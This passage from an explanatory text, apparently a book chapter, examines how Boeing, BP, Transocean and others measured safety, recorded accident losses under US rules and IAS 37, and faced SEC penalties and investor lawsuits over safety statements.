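The halt in deliveries drained even more cash. Airlines pay much of an aircraft's price when they receive it, so Boeing lost that income while still paying its workers and many of its suppliers. Boeing (2019) reported 806 commercial deliveries in 2018, including 256 MAXs. In 2019 it delivered 380 aircraft. Its operations generated $15.3 billion of cash in 2018, as Boeing told the SEC in January 2019, but used $2.4 billion in 2019 (Boeing, 2020), a swing of almost $18 billion. Boeing later recovered some of the money by delivering the stored aircraft, but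 only after a long delay, and some customers cancelled.

Aircraft makers can buy insurance that covers airlines' losses during a grounding, but the limits are low compared with the possible cost. In mid-2019 Boeing estimated that compensating airlines for the 737 MAX grounding would cost $6.1 billion, and it expected its insurers to cover $500 million, or about 8 percent of that.

The door-plug accident led to no death claims, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks. Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information*, a note to its accounts, records a $443 million reduction in 2024 revenue for compensation to airlines, or about $2.6 million per grounded aircraft. The FAA then limited MAX production for more than a year, according to AviationPros' *Boeing's Certification 'Hangover' Drags on With New 777X Issue*. Boeing's revenue from commercial aircraft fell by $11 billion in 2024,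 although a 53-day strike and losses on other models caused part of the fall.

An investor estimating the cost of the next accident should start with how much of a company's output depends on one model and how long a grounding might last, which matter more than the number of seats on the aircraft. Boeing publishes its deliveries by model, so outsiders can make a rough estimate, but they have to guess how much grounding insurance it has.

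### What an injury rate measures

Few companies put any safety statistic in their annual reports. Boeing states a goal of "zero workplace injuries" in its report for 2025 but doesn't give an injury rate in that passage. Transocean gives two incident rates for the same year. The total recordable incident rate covers work-related injuries and illnesses, generally those that need more than first aid, while the lost time incident rate covers only those that keep someone off work. Both are per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees.

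Transocean's rates were 0.19 and 0.00, over 11.5 million hours. The first means that the company had

$$0.19 \times \frac{11{,}500{,}000}{200{,}000} \approx 11 \text{ recordable cases.}$$

A single lost-time case would have produced a rate of 0.02, so there were none. This is a very good record. The average recordable rate in US private industry was 2.4 in 2023, more than twelve times as high.

A low injury rate is evidence of occupational safety, which means preventing individual accidents such as falls and crushed fingers. Process safety means preventing explosions, blowouts and large releases. It depends on different things, such as whether the cement in a well holds and whether the crew reads a pressure test correctly, so a company can be good at occupational safety and bad at process safety.

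A simple example shows how little investors learn about blowouts from one good year. Suppose a well-run fleet has a catastrophic blowout once in 30 years on average, and a badly run one once in 10 years. The well-run fleet has a 96.7 percent chance of getting through a given year without a blowout, and the badly run fleet has a 90 percent chance. An investor who thinks a driller is equally likely to be either kind, and then sees a year without a blowout, should put the chance that it is well run at

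$$\frac{0.967}{0.967 + 0.900} \approx 52 \text{ percent.}$$

Even ten years without a blowout, which is direct evidence about blowout risk, would raise the investor's estimate only from 50 percent to about 67 percent. The investor can learn even less from the 11 injuries, unless companies that prevent small injuries also tend to prevent blowouts.

Transocean's recordable incident rate would stay far below the US average even after an accident as deadly as the Deepwater Horizon, which killed 11 workers, nine of them Transocean employees. Adding nine deaths to the company's 2025 figures would raise the rate from 0.19 to 0.35, about one-seventh of the US average.

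BP had already been warned about relying on such rates. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Three years later, on the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident.

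### Transocean's best year

Transocean described 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, as "the best year in safety performance in our company's history" in its April 2011 proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders about executive pay and other matters before they vote. Transocean based this on the rate and severity of incidents across the whole company.

The measure also affected pay. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that safety made up 25 percent of the formula for executives' annual cash bonuses, and that they received two-thirds of the target amount for safety. That is about 17 percent of a full target bonus. In 2009, when four employees died at work, executives had received no safety bonus.

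William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, called the remarks "embarrassing". Within days, a Transocean executive acknowledged that some of the wording "may have been insensitive" and expressed deep regret for any pain it had caused. The company's senior executives later gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

Transocean apologised for the wording, but the way it measured safety was a bigger problem. The company probably calculated its rates correctly, and the proxy statement acknowledged the "tragic loss of life". But the formula gave executives most of their safety bonus in the year of the worst accident in the company's history, so it mainly rewarded them for preventing small accidents. Investors who relied on the same statistic would have concluded that Transocean was becoming safer.

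### Measures aimed at major accidents

Oil and chemical companies have a better measure for refineries and similar plants. Since 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, has sorted unplanned releases into tiers. Tier 1 events are the most serious, including releases above a set quantity and those that cause a death, an evacuation or a costly fire. Tier 2 events are smaller. Lower tiers cover near misses, such as a safety valve having to open, and companies mostly don't publish those figures.

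BP publishes the number of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in its annual report, while many chemical producers publish similar figures only in their sustainability reports. BP's total fell from 70 in 2020 to 39 in 2023. With numbers this large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though BP also sold some plants in those years. But the total doesn't reflect how bad the worst event was. The total fell to 50 in 2022, even though a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers that year.

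The NRC publishes performance indicators for each nuclear reactor every quarter. It rates each indicator, such as unplanned shutdowns or safety system failures, on a colour scale from green to red. Up to three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, for example, count as green. Exelon, which owned Constellation's reactors until 2022, used to tell investors in its annual report which NRC performance band its plants were in.

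These indicators measure the right kind of problem, but nearly all of them are green nearly all the time. The indicators for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been green before workers found, in March 2002, that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was still holding back the high-pressure water inside.

A 2016 rule requires offshore drillers to report blowout preventer failures in US waters. These reports contain close to what an investor in Transocean would want to know. But the government publishes the results without company names, so investors can track failures across the industry but can't compare drillers.

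Boeing publishes a yearly statistical summary of jet accidents, with rates for each model. These rates are of little use for a new model. The 737 MAX flew for more than a year before its first fatal crash, in October 2018. Late that year, FAA staff produced a more useful number, estimating that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

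The door-plug accident drew attention to data on production quality, such as hours spent on repairs and the number of jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moves down the line. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of 737 MAX production. Boeing now warns in its risk factors that it may have to delay production increases if its "production health key performance indicators" don't support them. Investors therefore know that the indicators can limit Boeing's revenue, but the warning doesn't include the indicators' values. In the opening letter of Boeing's *2024 Annual Report*, the chief executive says he is "extremely proud" of the progress on safety and quality.

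| Measure | In securities filings | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rates | Transocean gives both rates | Sustainability reports |
| Tier 1 and Tier 2 process-safety events | BP gives totals | Many chemical producers' sustainability reports |
| NRC performance indicators | Exelon gave a summary | NRC website, for each reactor |
| Blowout-preventer failures | Not usually given | Government statistics, without company names |
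| Accident rates by aircraft model | Not usually given | Boeing's yearly statistical summary |
| Aircraft production quality | Boeing mentions indicators, without values | Boeing's safety reports; FAA audits, mostly through the press |

Boeing puts more detail in documents outside its annual report, where it also has more freedom to choose the figures. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the yearly number of reports employees made through its confidential channel for safety and quality concerns rose by 220 percent. Boeing presents this as progress, and it may be, since workers who trust the system report more. But the number would also rise if the factories had more problems, and investors would need to know what employees reported to tell the difference. Boeing's 2026 sustainability report (2026) leaves out data from Spirit AeroSystems unless it notes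 otherwise. Boeing bought Spirit, which had built the fuselage of the Alaska Airlines aircraft, in December 2025, partly to improve quality.

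## Recording the loss after an accident

After an accident, a company usually has to record a loss long before anyone knows the final cost. BP first recorded $32.2 billion for the Deepwater Horizon spill, and the total eventually reached about twice that.

### The first report and the first set of accounts

US companies report important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's list of events that require the form includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor and, since 2023, a material cyberattack, but not explosions, crashes or oil spills. A company whose plant has burned down has to file only if the fire leads to a listed event, such as a default that lets lenders demand early repayment. Most companies would file anyway, partly because stock exchanges require them to publish important news promptly. BP, as a foreign company, uses Form 6-K to give the SEC what it has already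 published at home.

The company largely chooses what goes into these early reports, and they rarely estimate the total cost. BP announced only what it had spent so far, $350 million by 10 May 2010 and about $3.1 billion by 5 July. Three weeks later it published half-year accounts with the $32.2 billion charge, about ten times the 5 July figure.

If an accident happens after the end of the financial year but before the company publishes its accounts, the company records the loss in the new year. If the accident is serious, the company also describes it in a note to the old year's accounts and either estimates the financial effect or says that it can't. A door plug blew out of a Boeing plane flown by Alaska Airlines five days into 2024, so Boeing deducted its compensation to airlines from its revenue for 2024 rather than 2023.

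Companies treat news about an older accident differently. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* gives the example of a company that loses a lawsuit shortly after year-end. The company must record the loss in the year that has just closed, because the events behind the lawsuit had already happened. Boeing did this in January 2021, when it settled a criminal case over the 737 MAX and charged $744 million to its 2020 accounts.

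### A loss of between $2 billion and $8 billion

Under US rules, a company accrues a loss only if it is "probable", which means likely, but the rules set no percentage. BP follows the international standard, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), which calls such an accrual a provision and defines probable as more likely than not. A company with a 55 percent chance of losing a lawsuit would therefore need a provision under IAS 37, but under US rules it might only have to describe the case in a note.

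Companies have some influence over when they record a loss. According to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*, a US company that offers to settle a lawsuit must normally accrue at least the amount of the offer, even if it withdraws the offer before publishing its accounts. A company that wants to avoid an accrual this quarter therefore has a reason to delay its offer. US companies may also choose whether to accrue expected legal fees or record them as the lawyers do the work, if they do so consistently.

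Suppose a company is sure to owe something for an accident, and believes the amount is between $2 billion and $8 billion, with no figure more likely than any other. Under US rules it accrues the minimum, $2 billion, and discloses that it could lose up to $6 billion more. Under IAS 37, it uses the middle of the range:

$$\frac{\$2 \text{ billion} + \$8 \text{ billion}}{2} = \$5 \text{ billion.}$$

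The company's pre-tax profit for the year would be $3 billion higher under US rules after the same accident. It would probably have to record more losses later, because it would have recorded the lowest estimate in the range, and the actual loss is very unlikely to be lower.

IAS 37 can also give a higher figure than US rules when one outcome is the most likely. Suppose a single lawsuit has a 60 percent chance of costing the company $2 billion and a 40 percent chance of costing it $8 billion, which gives a probability-weighted average of $4.4 billion. A US company would probably accrue $2 billion, since KPMG notes that the US measure is the amount the company expects to pay, not the weighted average. IAS 37 requires more than $2 billion because the other possible outcome is higher, but it doesn't specify how much more.

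Discounting has the opposite effect, because IAS 37 requires companies to reduce a provision to its present value when the difference is material, while US rules generally forbid this for loss contingencies. Under IAS 37, if the company expected to pay the $5 billion in three years and used a 4 percent rate, it would record about $4.4 billion now and the rest as a borrowing cost over the three years.

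### Adding a $1 billion insurance claim

Now suppose the company claims $1 billion from its insurer. Deloitte's *Loss Recovery and Gain Contingency Models* explains that a US company can record the claim once payment is probable, which it can support with confirmation from the insurer or a legal opinion that the policy covers the loss. IAS 37 requires payment to be virtually certain. Ignoring discounting, the loss after insurance would be:

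| Insurer's position | US rules | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't replied, but lawyers consider payment probable | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Denies the claim | Normally $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Has agreed to pay | $1 billion | $4 billion |

In the first case, the loss is five times as large under IAS 37, although the company may mention the claim in a note. In the second, US companies are presumed unable to record the money. SEC staff expect a company that records a disputed claim anyway to disclose the amount and explain why it expects to be paid.

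Under both systems, the company can't use the claim to turn a loss into a profit until much later. If the insurance claim were $3 billion, a US company with a $2 billion accrual could record only $2 billion of it. The other $1 billion would be a gain, which the company generally can't record until the insurer settles and stops contesting payment. Transocean expected a gain of this kind on its sunken rig.

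The company must review all these estimates whenever it reports. Any change affects profit in the current period, and the earlier accounts stay as they were unless they contained an error.

### BP's $40.9 billion charge

BP recorded a charge of $40.9 billion for 2010, with $32.2 billion in the second quarter, $7.7 billion in the third and $1.0 billion in the fourth. On its preferred measure of profit, BP earned $14.0 billion in 2009 and lost $4.9 billion in 2010, according to its *Final Results Part 1 of 2*. BP expected the charge to reduce its taxes by $12.9 billion, and it had paid out only $17.7 billion in cash by the end of 2010.

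In draft notes to its 2010 accounts, which it sent to the SEC, BP (2011) divided the charge as follows:

| Part of the 2010 charge | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Litigation and claims | 15.1 |
| Spill response | 13.6 |
| Trust fund, beyond the claims BP could estimate | 7.3 |
| Clean Water Act penalties | 3.5 |
| Environmental costs | 1.0 |
| Other costs and interest | 0.4 |
| Total | 40.9 |

BP had promised to pay $20 billion into a trust fund for claimants, so it charged the whole amount in 2010 (slightly less after discounting), even though it said it could reliably estimate only $12.6 billion of the claims on the fund. As a result, it could later add $7.4 billion to those estimates without reducing its profit.

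BP used insurers' statistical methods to estimate future claims from individuals, businesses, states and local governments at $6 billion to $13 billion. It recorded $9.2 billion as its best estimate, on top of the $3.4 billion it had already paid. US rules would probably have given a similar figure, because they also use the best estimate if there is one. Without a best estimate, BP would have recorded $6 billion under US rules and $9.5 billion under IAS 37.

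BP calculated the penalty under the Clean Water Act from the flow of oil, less the 850,000 barrels that ships had collected:

$$(47{,}500 \times 85 - 850{,}000) \times \$1{,}100 \approx \$3.5 \text{ billion.}$$

BP estimated that 3.2 million barrels of oil had reached the sea, while the government estimated 4.05 million. In 2015 the court settled on 3.19 million, almost exactly BP's figure. But BP had also assumed that no court would find it grossly negligent, and it eventually agreed to a penalty of $5.5 billion.

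BP said that it could not reliably estimate four other costs:

- most of the damages for harm to natural resources
- the more than 400 civil lawsuits against it
- fines and penalties other than those under the Clean Water Act
- legal fees more than two years ahead

BP also recorded none of the $6 billion that it had billed its partners in the well, Anadarko and the Mitsui subsidiary MOEX, by the end of 2010, because both withheld payment. It had no large outside insurance claim to record either, since it generally bought insurance only where a law or contract required it.

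### How BP's total grew

In 2011 BP reported a net credit of $3.7 billion for the spill, after settlements with its two partners and two contractors. This reduced the running total to $37.2 billion. The total rose again in November 2012, when BP settled criminal charges and an SEC case for $4.5 billion, which accounts for most of the $4.1 billion that BP charged in that quarter. The total changed little over the next two years. BP reported a charge of only $469 million for 2013, and the total was $43.5 billion at the end of 2014, so an investor could reasonably have thought that the largest charges were over.

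BP then added about $12 billion in 2015, mostly for a settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments. It added another $7 billion in 2016. BP did not say that it could estimate all its remaining material liabilities until July 2016, more than six years after the accident. In its annual report for that year, it put the total at $63 billion, which rose to about $65 billion in 2017. BP was still paying $0.1 billion a quarter at the end of 2020 (BP, 2021).

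| Cost | 2010 accounts | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spill response | $13.6 billion | More than $14 billion |
| Claims by individuals, businesses, states and local governments | $12.6 billion, including $3.4 billion already paid | More than $20 billion |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $3.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Natural resource damages | $0.4 billion, for assessment and emergency work | Up to $8.8 billion |
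| Criminal and SEC settlements | No estimate | $4.5 billion |
| Recoveries from partners and contractors | None recorded | $5.4 billion |
| Total, before tax | $40.9 billion | About $65 billion |

The total also includes legal fees, administration and other items, and the effects of discounting. BP's estimate for the spill response was the most accurate, probably because it had already done most of the work and knew the daily cost of ships and crews. Its estimates were much less accurate for claims that depended on courts and negotiations. The claims in the second row ended up above the top of BP's range, which BP had warned in its notes could happen.

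### Boeing's 737 MAX charges

Boeing's costs from the 737 MAX reached its accounts at different times, depending on the type of cost.

Boeing recorded compensation to airlines as a reduction in revenue as soon as it could estimate the amount. In mid-2019 it took a first charge of $5.6 billion after insurance, assuming that regulators would let the 737 MAX fly again late that year. They didn't, and in January 2020 Boeing added $2.6 billion. The total for 2019 was $8.3 billion, about 50% more than the first estimate. Aviation Week later put Boeing's liability at $9.1 billion, apparently before insurance. The further increase was small, although US regulators kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. Airlines needed far fewer aircraft during the pandemic, which probably helped Boeing in the negotiations.

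An investor looking only at Boeing's 2019 loss would have missed most of the increase in 737 production costs, because Boeing spreads these costs over many years of deliveries. It estimates the total cost of building several thousand 737s and charges an average share to each aircraft it delivers. Aviation Week reported that Boeing raised this estimate by $6.3 billion during 2019. If the increase were spread over 3,000 undelivered aircraft, for example, the profit on each would fall by about $2 million.

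Boeing treated the cost of running an idle or very slow factory as abnormal and recorded it as it arose. In January 2020 it expected about $4 billion of these costs, mostly that year. It ended up incurring them over a longer period, and Boeing (2021) reported $468 million for the fourth quarter of 2020.

| Cost | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines, after insurance | $5.6 billion (mid-2019) | $8.3 billion (end of 2019) |
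| Higher production costs | $1.0 billion (early 2019) | $6.3 billion (end of 2019) |
| Abnormal production costs | About $4 billion (January 2020) | About $4.5 billion (end of 2021) |
| Settlements with the Justice Department, excluding compensation to airlines | $744 million (2020) | About $1.4 billion (2025) |
| Lawsuits by victims' families | No total | No total |

Investors can follow the first three rows from quarter to quarter, but have never had a total for the lawsuits.

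### "Cannot estimate the loss"

Lawyers have good reasons to prefer this phrase to a number. If a company with one huge lawsuit records $3 billion for it, the other side learns that the company expects to pay at least that much, and is unlikely to settle for less. Investors can also sue if the figure proves too low, but it is hard for them to prove that a company could have made an estimate and chose not to. IAS 37 lets a company withhold information that would seriously damage its position in a dispute, but only in "extremely rare cases", and the company must say why. US rules have no similar exemption, which makes the phrase more tempting for US companies.

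Sometimes a company cannot reliably estimate a loss after an accident. BP (2011) told the SEC that scientists had to study some birds, turtles and fish for at least one breeding season to measure the harm, and that most of the lawsuits had barely begun. Any single estimate of those costs in February 2011 would have been close to a guess.

But investors were missing a lot of information. Natural resource damages and the criminal and SEC settlements eventually cost BP about $13 billion more than it had recorded for them in 2010. Tokyo Electric's first accounts after Fukushima left out compensation for victims, which became the largest part of the accident's cost.

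Giving no estimate can also hurt the company, because investors will make their own, and theirs may be higher. BP's shares lost more than half their value, or roughly $100 billion, between the accident and late June 2010, far more than the spill eventually cost. Fears about the dividend and BP's future in the US contributed to the fall, and an early estimate might not have helped much because the well was still leaking.

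Under IAS 37, a company should be able to find a range of possible outcomes, and so make an estimate, "except in extremely rare cases". The Deepwater Horizon spill may have been such a case, but it is harder to believe that four separate costs all were. The doubt is greater because BP's third-quarter report listed future claims under the Oil Pollution Act among the costs it couldn't estimate, and BP had an estimate for them by the end of the year.

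In January 2011 the SEC's staff asked BP to disclose what information would allow it to estimate the remaining costs, how it was obtaining that information and when it expected to have it. They didn't insist on a number. BP replied that IAS 37 didn't require these disclosures. The staff disagreed, and within a week BP had added to its draft that understanding the damage to natural resources would take at least a year, "and perhaps materially longer". The claims for that damage took more than four years to settle.

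The staff got more from their questions about the Clean Water Act penalty. At their request, BP disclosed the number of barrels it had assumed, the rate it had used and the $4,300-a-barrel rate for gross negligence. Investors could then calculate that the penalty might reach $13.7 billion, although BP had recorded only $3.5 billion. BP didn't have to predict that it would lose in court. Disclosing the inputs seems a good compromise where a law sets the maximum penalty, but it wouldn't work for 400 lawsuits with no legal limit on damages.

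US companies that can't estimate a loss must say so, and The Tax Adviser says they should also explain why. In July 2010, just after the Macondo well was capped, the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies also disclose claims already made against them when a loss was remote but could be severe. According to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*, the Board dropped the project two years later and left the SEC's staff to press companies to follow the existing rules. PwC says the staff still often ask companies about their estimates of possible losses.

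The proposal applied only to claims that someone had already made, so it would not have covered future accidents. It would mainly have helped investors in the months after an accident, when a company can still classify the largest claims against it as remote and not disclose them.

The International Accounting Standards Board is revising IAS 37, and its members were still discussing the changes on 18 November 2026. According to Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvement to IAS 37*, the proposals deal with when an obligation exists, which costs to include and how to discount them. They would not change the exception for losses that a company says it can't estimate.

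## Statements that led to penalties and investor lawsuits

BP paid $525 million in an SEC case over its estimate of how fast oil was escaping from the well after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The SEC did not fine BP for telling investors that it could not estimate several of its largest costs. The SEC later penalised Boeing for public assurances it made after two crashes, and the Brazilian mining company Vale for claims it had made about its dams before one collapsed.

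In some of these cases, the SEC only has to show that the company was careless. Investors who sue over an annual report or a press release generally have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and that the false statement caused their loss. They usually bring a class action, a single lawsuit for everyone who bought the shares in a certain period, because most individual losses are too small to justify the cost of a separate case.

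### BP's estimate of 5,000 barrels a day

On 29 April 2010, nine days after the explosion, BP reported to the SEC that oil was escaping at a rate "currently estimated at up to 5,000 barrels a day". It repeated the figure the next day. In a third report, on 4 May, it attributed an estimate of "some 5,000 barrels" to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's ocean agency. The SEC's *Complaint* (2012) lists what else BP had or soon received:

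| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| By 22 April | BP engineer's model of paths the oil might take | 64,000 to 146,000 |
| By 25 April | Outside analysis of oil on the water | Up to 10,000 |
| 27 April | BP engineer, partly from temperatures along the pipe | 5,000 to 22,000 |
| By 28 April | BP executive's spreadsheets | 1,000 to 14,000 |
| 30 April | BP engineer's analysis | 5,000 to 40,000 |
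| 9 May | BP contractor's model | 37,000 to 87,000 |
| 16 May | BP engineer, from the pressure in the reservoir | 86,600 |
| 2 August | Final estimate by government and university scientists | 52,700 to 62,200 |

The highest of these figures, 146,000, was more than twice the real rate, so BP would have been wrong to present it as its best estimate. But 5,000 was at or near the bottom of most of the ranges, and according to the SEC (2012), BP had no data suggesting that it was an upper limit. The spreadsheets did give a "best guess" of 5,000 to 6,000, but the executive who made them had never estimated an oil flow before and began by consulting Wikipedia.

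Investors needed the rate to estimate BP's Clean Water Act penalty. At $1,100 a barrel, 87 days at 5,000 barrels would cost BP about $480 million. At 60,000 barrels, the same calculation gives

$$60{,}000 \times 87 \times \$1{,}100 \approx \$5.7 \text{ billion.}$$

BP had several chances to correct the figure but never amended the three reports. On 14 May a senior executive said on television that the true rate was probably not "wildly different". The next morning a BP engineer emailed colleagues that they should be "very cautious standing behind a 5,000 bopd figure", because the company's models allowed for rates up to about 100,000 barrels a day. The email led to no discussion of the reports. On 24 May BP collected about 6,100 barrels through a tube in the broken pipe, more than the reported rate for the whole leak, and oil was still escaping around the tube.

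BP could argue that it had repeatedly described the flow as uncertain and that the government had published the same number. IBTimes UK's *Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* reports that in a separate trial over the pollution, BP's lawyer denied that the company had misrepresented the size of the leak and said it had made reasonable decisions based on what was known at each stage. The report of 4 May may have been literally accurate, since NOAA had made that estimate. The SEC alleged that BP told a half-truth by passing on NOAA's figure without mentioning its own higher ones, and that it either knew the reports were misleading or was severely reckless.

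BP settled with the SEC in November 2012 for $525 million, the third-largest penalty in the agency's history at the time but only about a week of BP's 2011 profit. BP also agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges. Oil & Gas 360 reports that one of them concerned flow estimates BP had given to a member of Congress. The SEC put the penalty into a fund for investors, and a case history from NYU Law shows that the court was still approving plans to distribute the money in July 2023.

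### BP's safety promises before the blowout

BP's investors also sued over statements it had made before the accident. Judge Keith Ellison in Houston narrowed their case three times, and threw out statements where, for example, investors had not shown that the speaker knew they were false. Three groups of earlier statements remained:

- BP had reported progress on the reforms that the Baker panel recommended after the Texas City refinery explosion. Investors alleged that little had changed.
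- BP had described a new safety management system as covering all its businesses worldwide. Investors alleged that it left out rigs owned by contractors, including the Deepwater Horizon, and that BP hadn't yet introduced it in the Gulf.
- BP had told the offshore regulator that it could respond to a catastrophic spill. Investors alleged that it lacked the plans and equipment.

The third group of statements came from plans filed with a safety regulator, not the SEC. Investors argued that the market could read those plans too, so a company should assume that investors as well as engineers may check what it tells a safety agency.

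The investors never got a ruling on whether these statements were fraudulent, because they and the courts disagreed on how to measure their losses. They sought damages for the whole fall in BP's share price after the blowout, arguing that BP had hidden a risk that then came true. Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2015), in *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.*, used a hypothetical example to explain the difficulty. Suppose the true risk of a major spill was 2 percent and BP had led investors to believe it was 0.5 percent. A cautious pension fund that never accepts a risk above 1 percent would not have bought the shares had it known the true risk, while a bolder fund would still have bought them, at a slightly lower price.

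Adding share prices shows how far apart the two funds' losses are. If a share is worth $60 without a spill and $30 after one, the false figure made buyers overpay by

$$(0.02 - 0.005) \times \$30 = \$0.45 \text{ a share.}$$

The bolder fund, which would have bought BP shares anyway, lost 45 cents a share because of the misstatement, while the cautious fund lost nearly $30 a share because it would otherwise have owned none. The investors' economist, Chad Coffman, had no way to distinguish between these two kinds of buyer, so the appeals court upheld Judge Ellison's refusal to let the investors sue as a class. They then tried to switch to another measure of loss, but Ellison had already given them two attempts and refused a third.

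Troutman's *High Court Review Sought in Deepwater Horizon Securities Litigation* describes investors' petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2016. Large funds could still sue individually, and dozens did.

Investors who bought after the explosion did better. They claimed only that the false flow rate had kept the share price too high until the truth emerged, and Coffman could measure that effect in the same way for every buyer. The appeals court let their class stand, and BP settled with them for $175 million in 2016. Those who had bought before the explosion, relying on BP's promises of safety, got nothing as a group.

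### Boeing's assurances after the crashes

In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that picked out facts from an Indonesian government report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance. In it, Boeing called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already found that MCAS, the software involved in the crash, posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it, but the press release mentioned neither the finding nor the redesign.

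Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, made the second set of statements in April 2019, about six weeks after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. He told analysts and reporters that there was no "surprise or gap" in how the MAX won approval, and that Boeing had rechecked and confirmed that it followed its usual steps. The SEC found that he knew of information that cast doubt on part of that process.

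Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged them only with negligence, so it did not have to show that either meant to deceive. It also limited its case to statements made after the first crash, just as it had limited its BP case to statements made after the blowout. By then each company had an internal document that contradicted its public account. Before an accident, evidence of what managers knew is usually more scattered and easier to explain away.

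In *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, investors allege that a senior MAX pilot described MCAS as "running rampant" in a simulator in November 2016, and that Boeing knew by August 2017 that a warning light for faulty sensors didn't work on most of the fleet. When the pilot's messages became public in October 2019, Boeing's shares fell 6.8 percent in a day, or about $25 a share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*.

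A federal judge in Illinois let these investors sue Boeing as a class on 16 March 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Boeing Investors Secure Class Cert. In 737 Max Fraud Suit*). Boeing appealed, and in May the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*).

A second group of investors sued over the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Boeing's shares fell 8 percent on the next trading day. The investors blamed 40 statements from the previous three years. The appeals court's ruling, published by FindLaw as *Office of the General Treasurer v. The Boeing Company*, reproduces some of them, including one that reads in full, "Safety dominates Boeing."

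Coffman was again the investors' economist. Before the trial judge approved the class in March 2025, Coffman offered several ways to measure the loss without choosing one. Less than a week after the approval, he chose a method and calculated that each statement had kept the share price at least 9.58 percent too high. The appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, reversed the approval on 20 July 2026. It held that investors must commit to a method before a judge approves the class, and found it speculative that 40 statements on different subjects, made over three years, could all have had exactly the same effect.

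Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* (2026) calls it a potentially significant hurdle for investors. BFA Law points out that other courts, including the one in Illinois, have accepted the same general approach to damages. Mealey's *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (2026) reported in September that the investors had asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider.

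Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee safety, regardless of what the company told investors. Insurers paid $237.5 million in 2021 to settle such a suit against Boeing's directors over the MAX crashes. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in August 2026 a court dismissed a similar suit against the company's directors and officers over the door plug.

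### Vague praise and factual claims

Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over statements like "Safety dominates Boeing", which lawyers call puffery. Nearly every company makes such statements, nobody can measure them, and judges assume that a reasonable investor ignores them. Courts are less likely to dismiss a lawsuit over a statement about a particular fact, because someone can compare it with the company's records.

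| Usually too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|
| Safety is our highest priority | The safety system covers every operation (BP) |
| We have a culture of speaking up | We are ending the practice of moving unfinished aircraft down the line (Boeing) |
| We are committed to responsible mining | An auditor has certified every dam as stable (Vale) |

Boeing had said it was eliminating traveled work, the practice of finishing work further down the production line than planned, but a whistleblower alleged that it continued. On the Alaska Airlines aircraft, Boeing found bad parts when the fuselage arrived but did not fix them until 19 days later, further down the line, and the door plug lost its bolts during that repair.

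Whether a general statement about safety can support a lawsuit depends on context. The investors who sued Boeing over the door-plug accident argued that even general statements matter to people buying shares when safety is central to the business, when a company makes them to calm investors after an accident, or when it repeats them dozens of times. The trial judge let the case go ahead without ruling on each statement. Boeing objected to the argument about repetition, saying that if the statements misled investors only through repetition, the share price could not have been too high by a constant amount from the start.

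In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had cited an injury rate lower than the industry's. Investors sued, alleging that the rate left out injuries and that the mine had a long record of serious violations. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, rejecting Massey's argument that its safety statements were only vague praise. The company that had bought Massey later settled the suit for $265 million.

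Prosecutors had less success with a more general statement. After the explosion, Massey told investors that it did not condone safety violations and tried to follow every rule. In 2015 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of charges that this statement deceived investors. The acquittal suggests that it is hard to prove a company was not trying to follow the rules. It doesn't show that the statement was safe to make, because a criminal case needs stronger proof than a lawsuit.

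Boeing's claim that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft ever flown falls between puffery and a specific statement of fact. In an advertisement, it would probably pass as puffery, but Boeing made the claim a month after a fatal MAX crash, while it was working on a fix. Because Boeing settled, no court decided whether that context made the claim specific enough to be actionable.

### Vale's safety certificates

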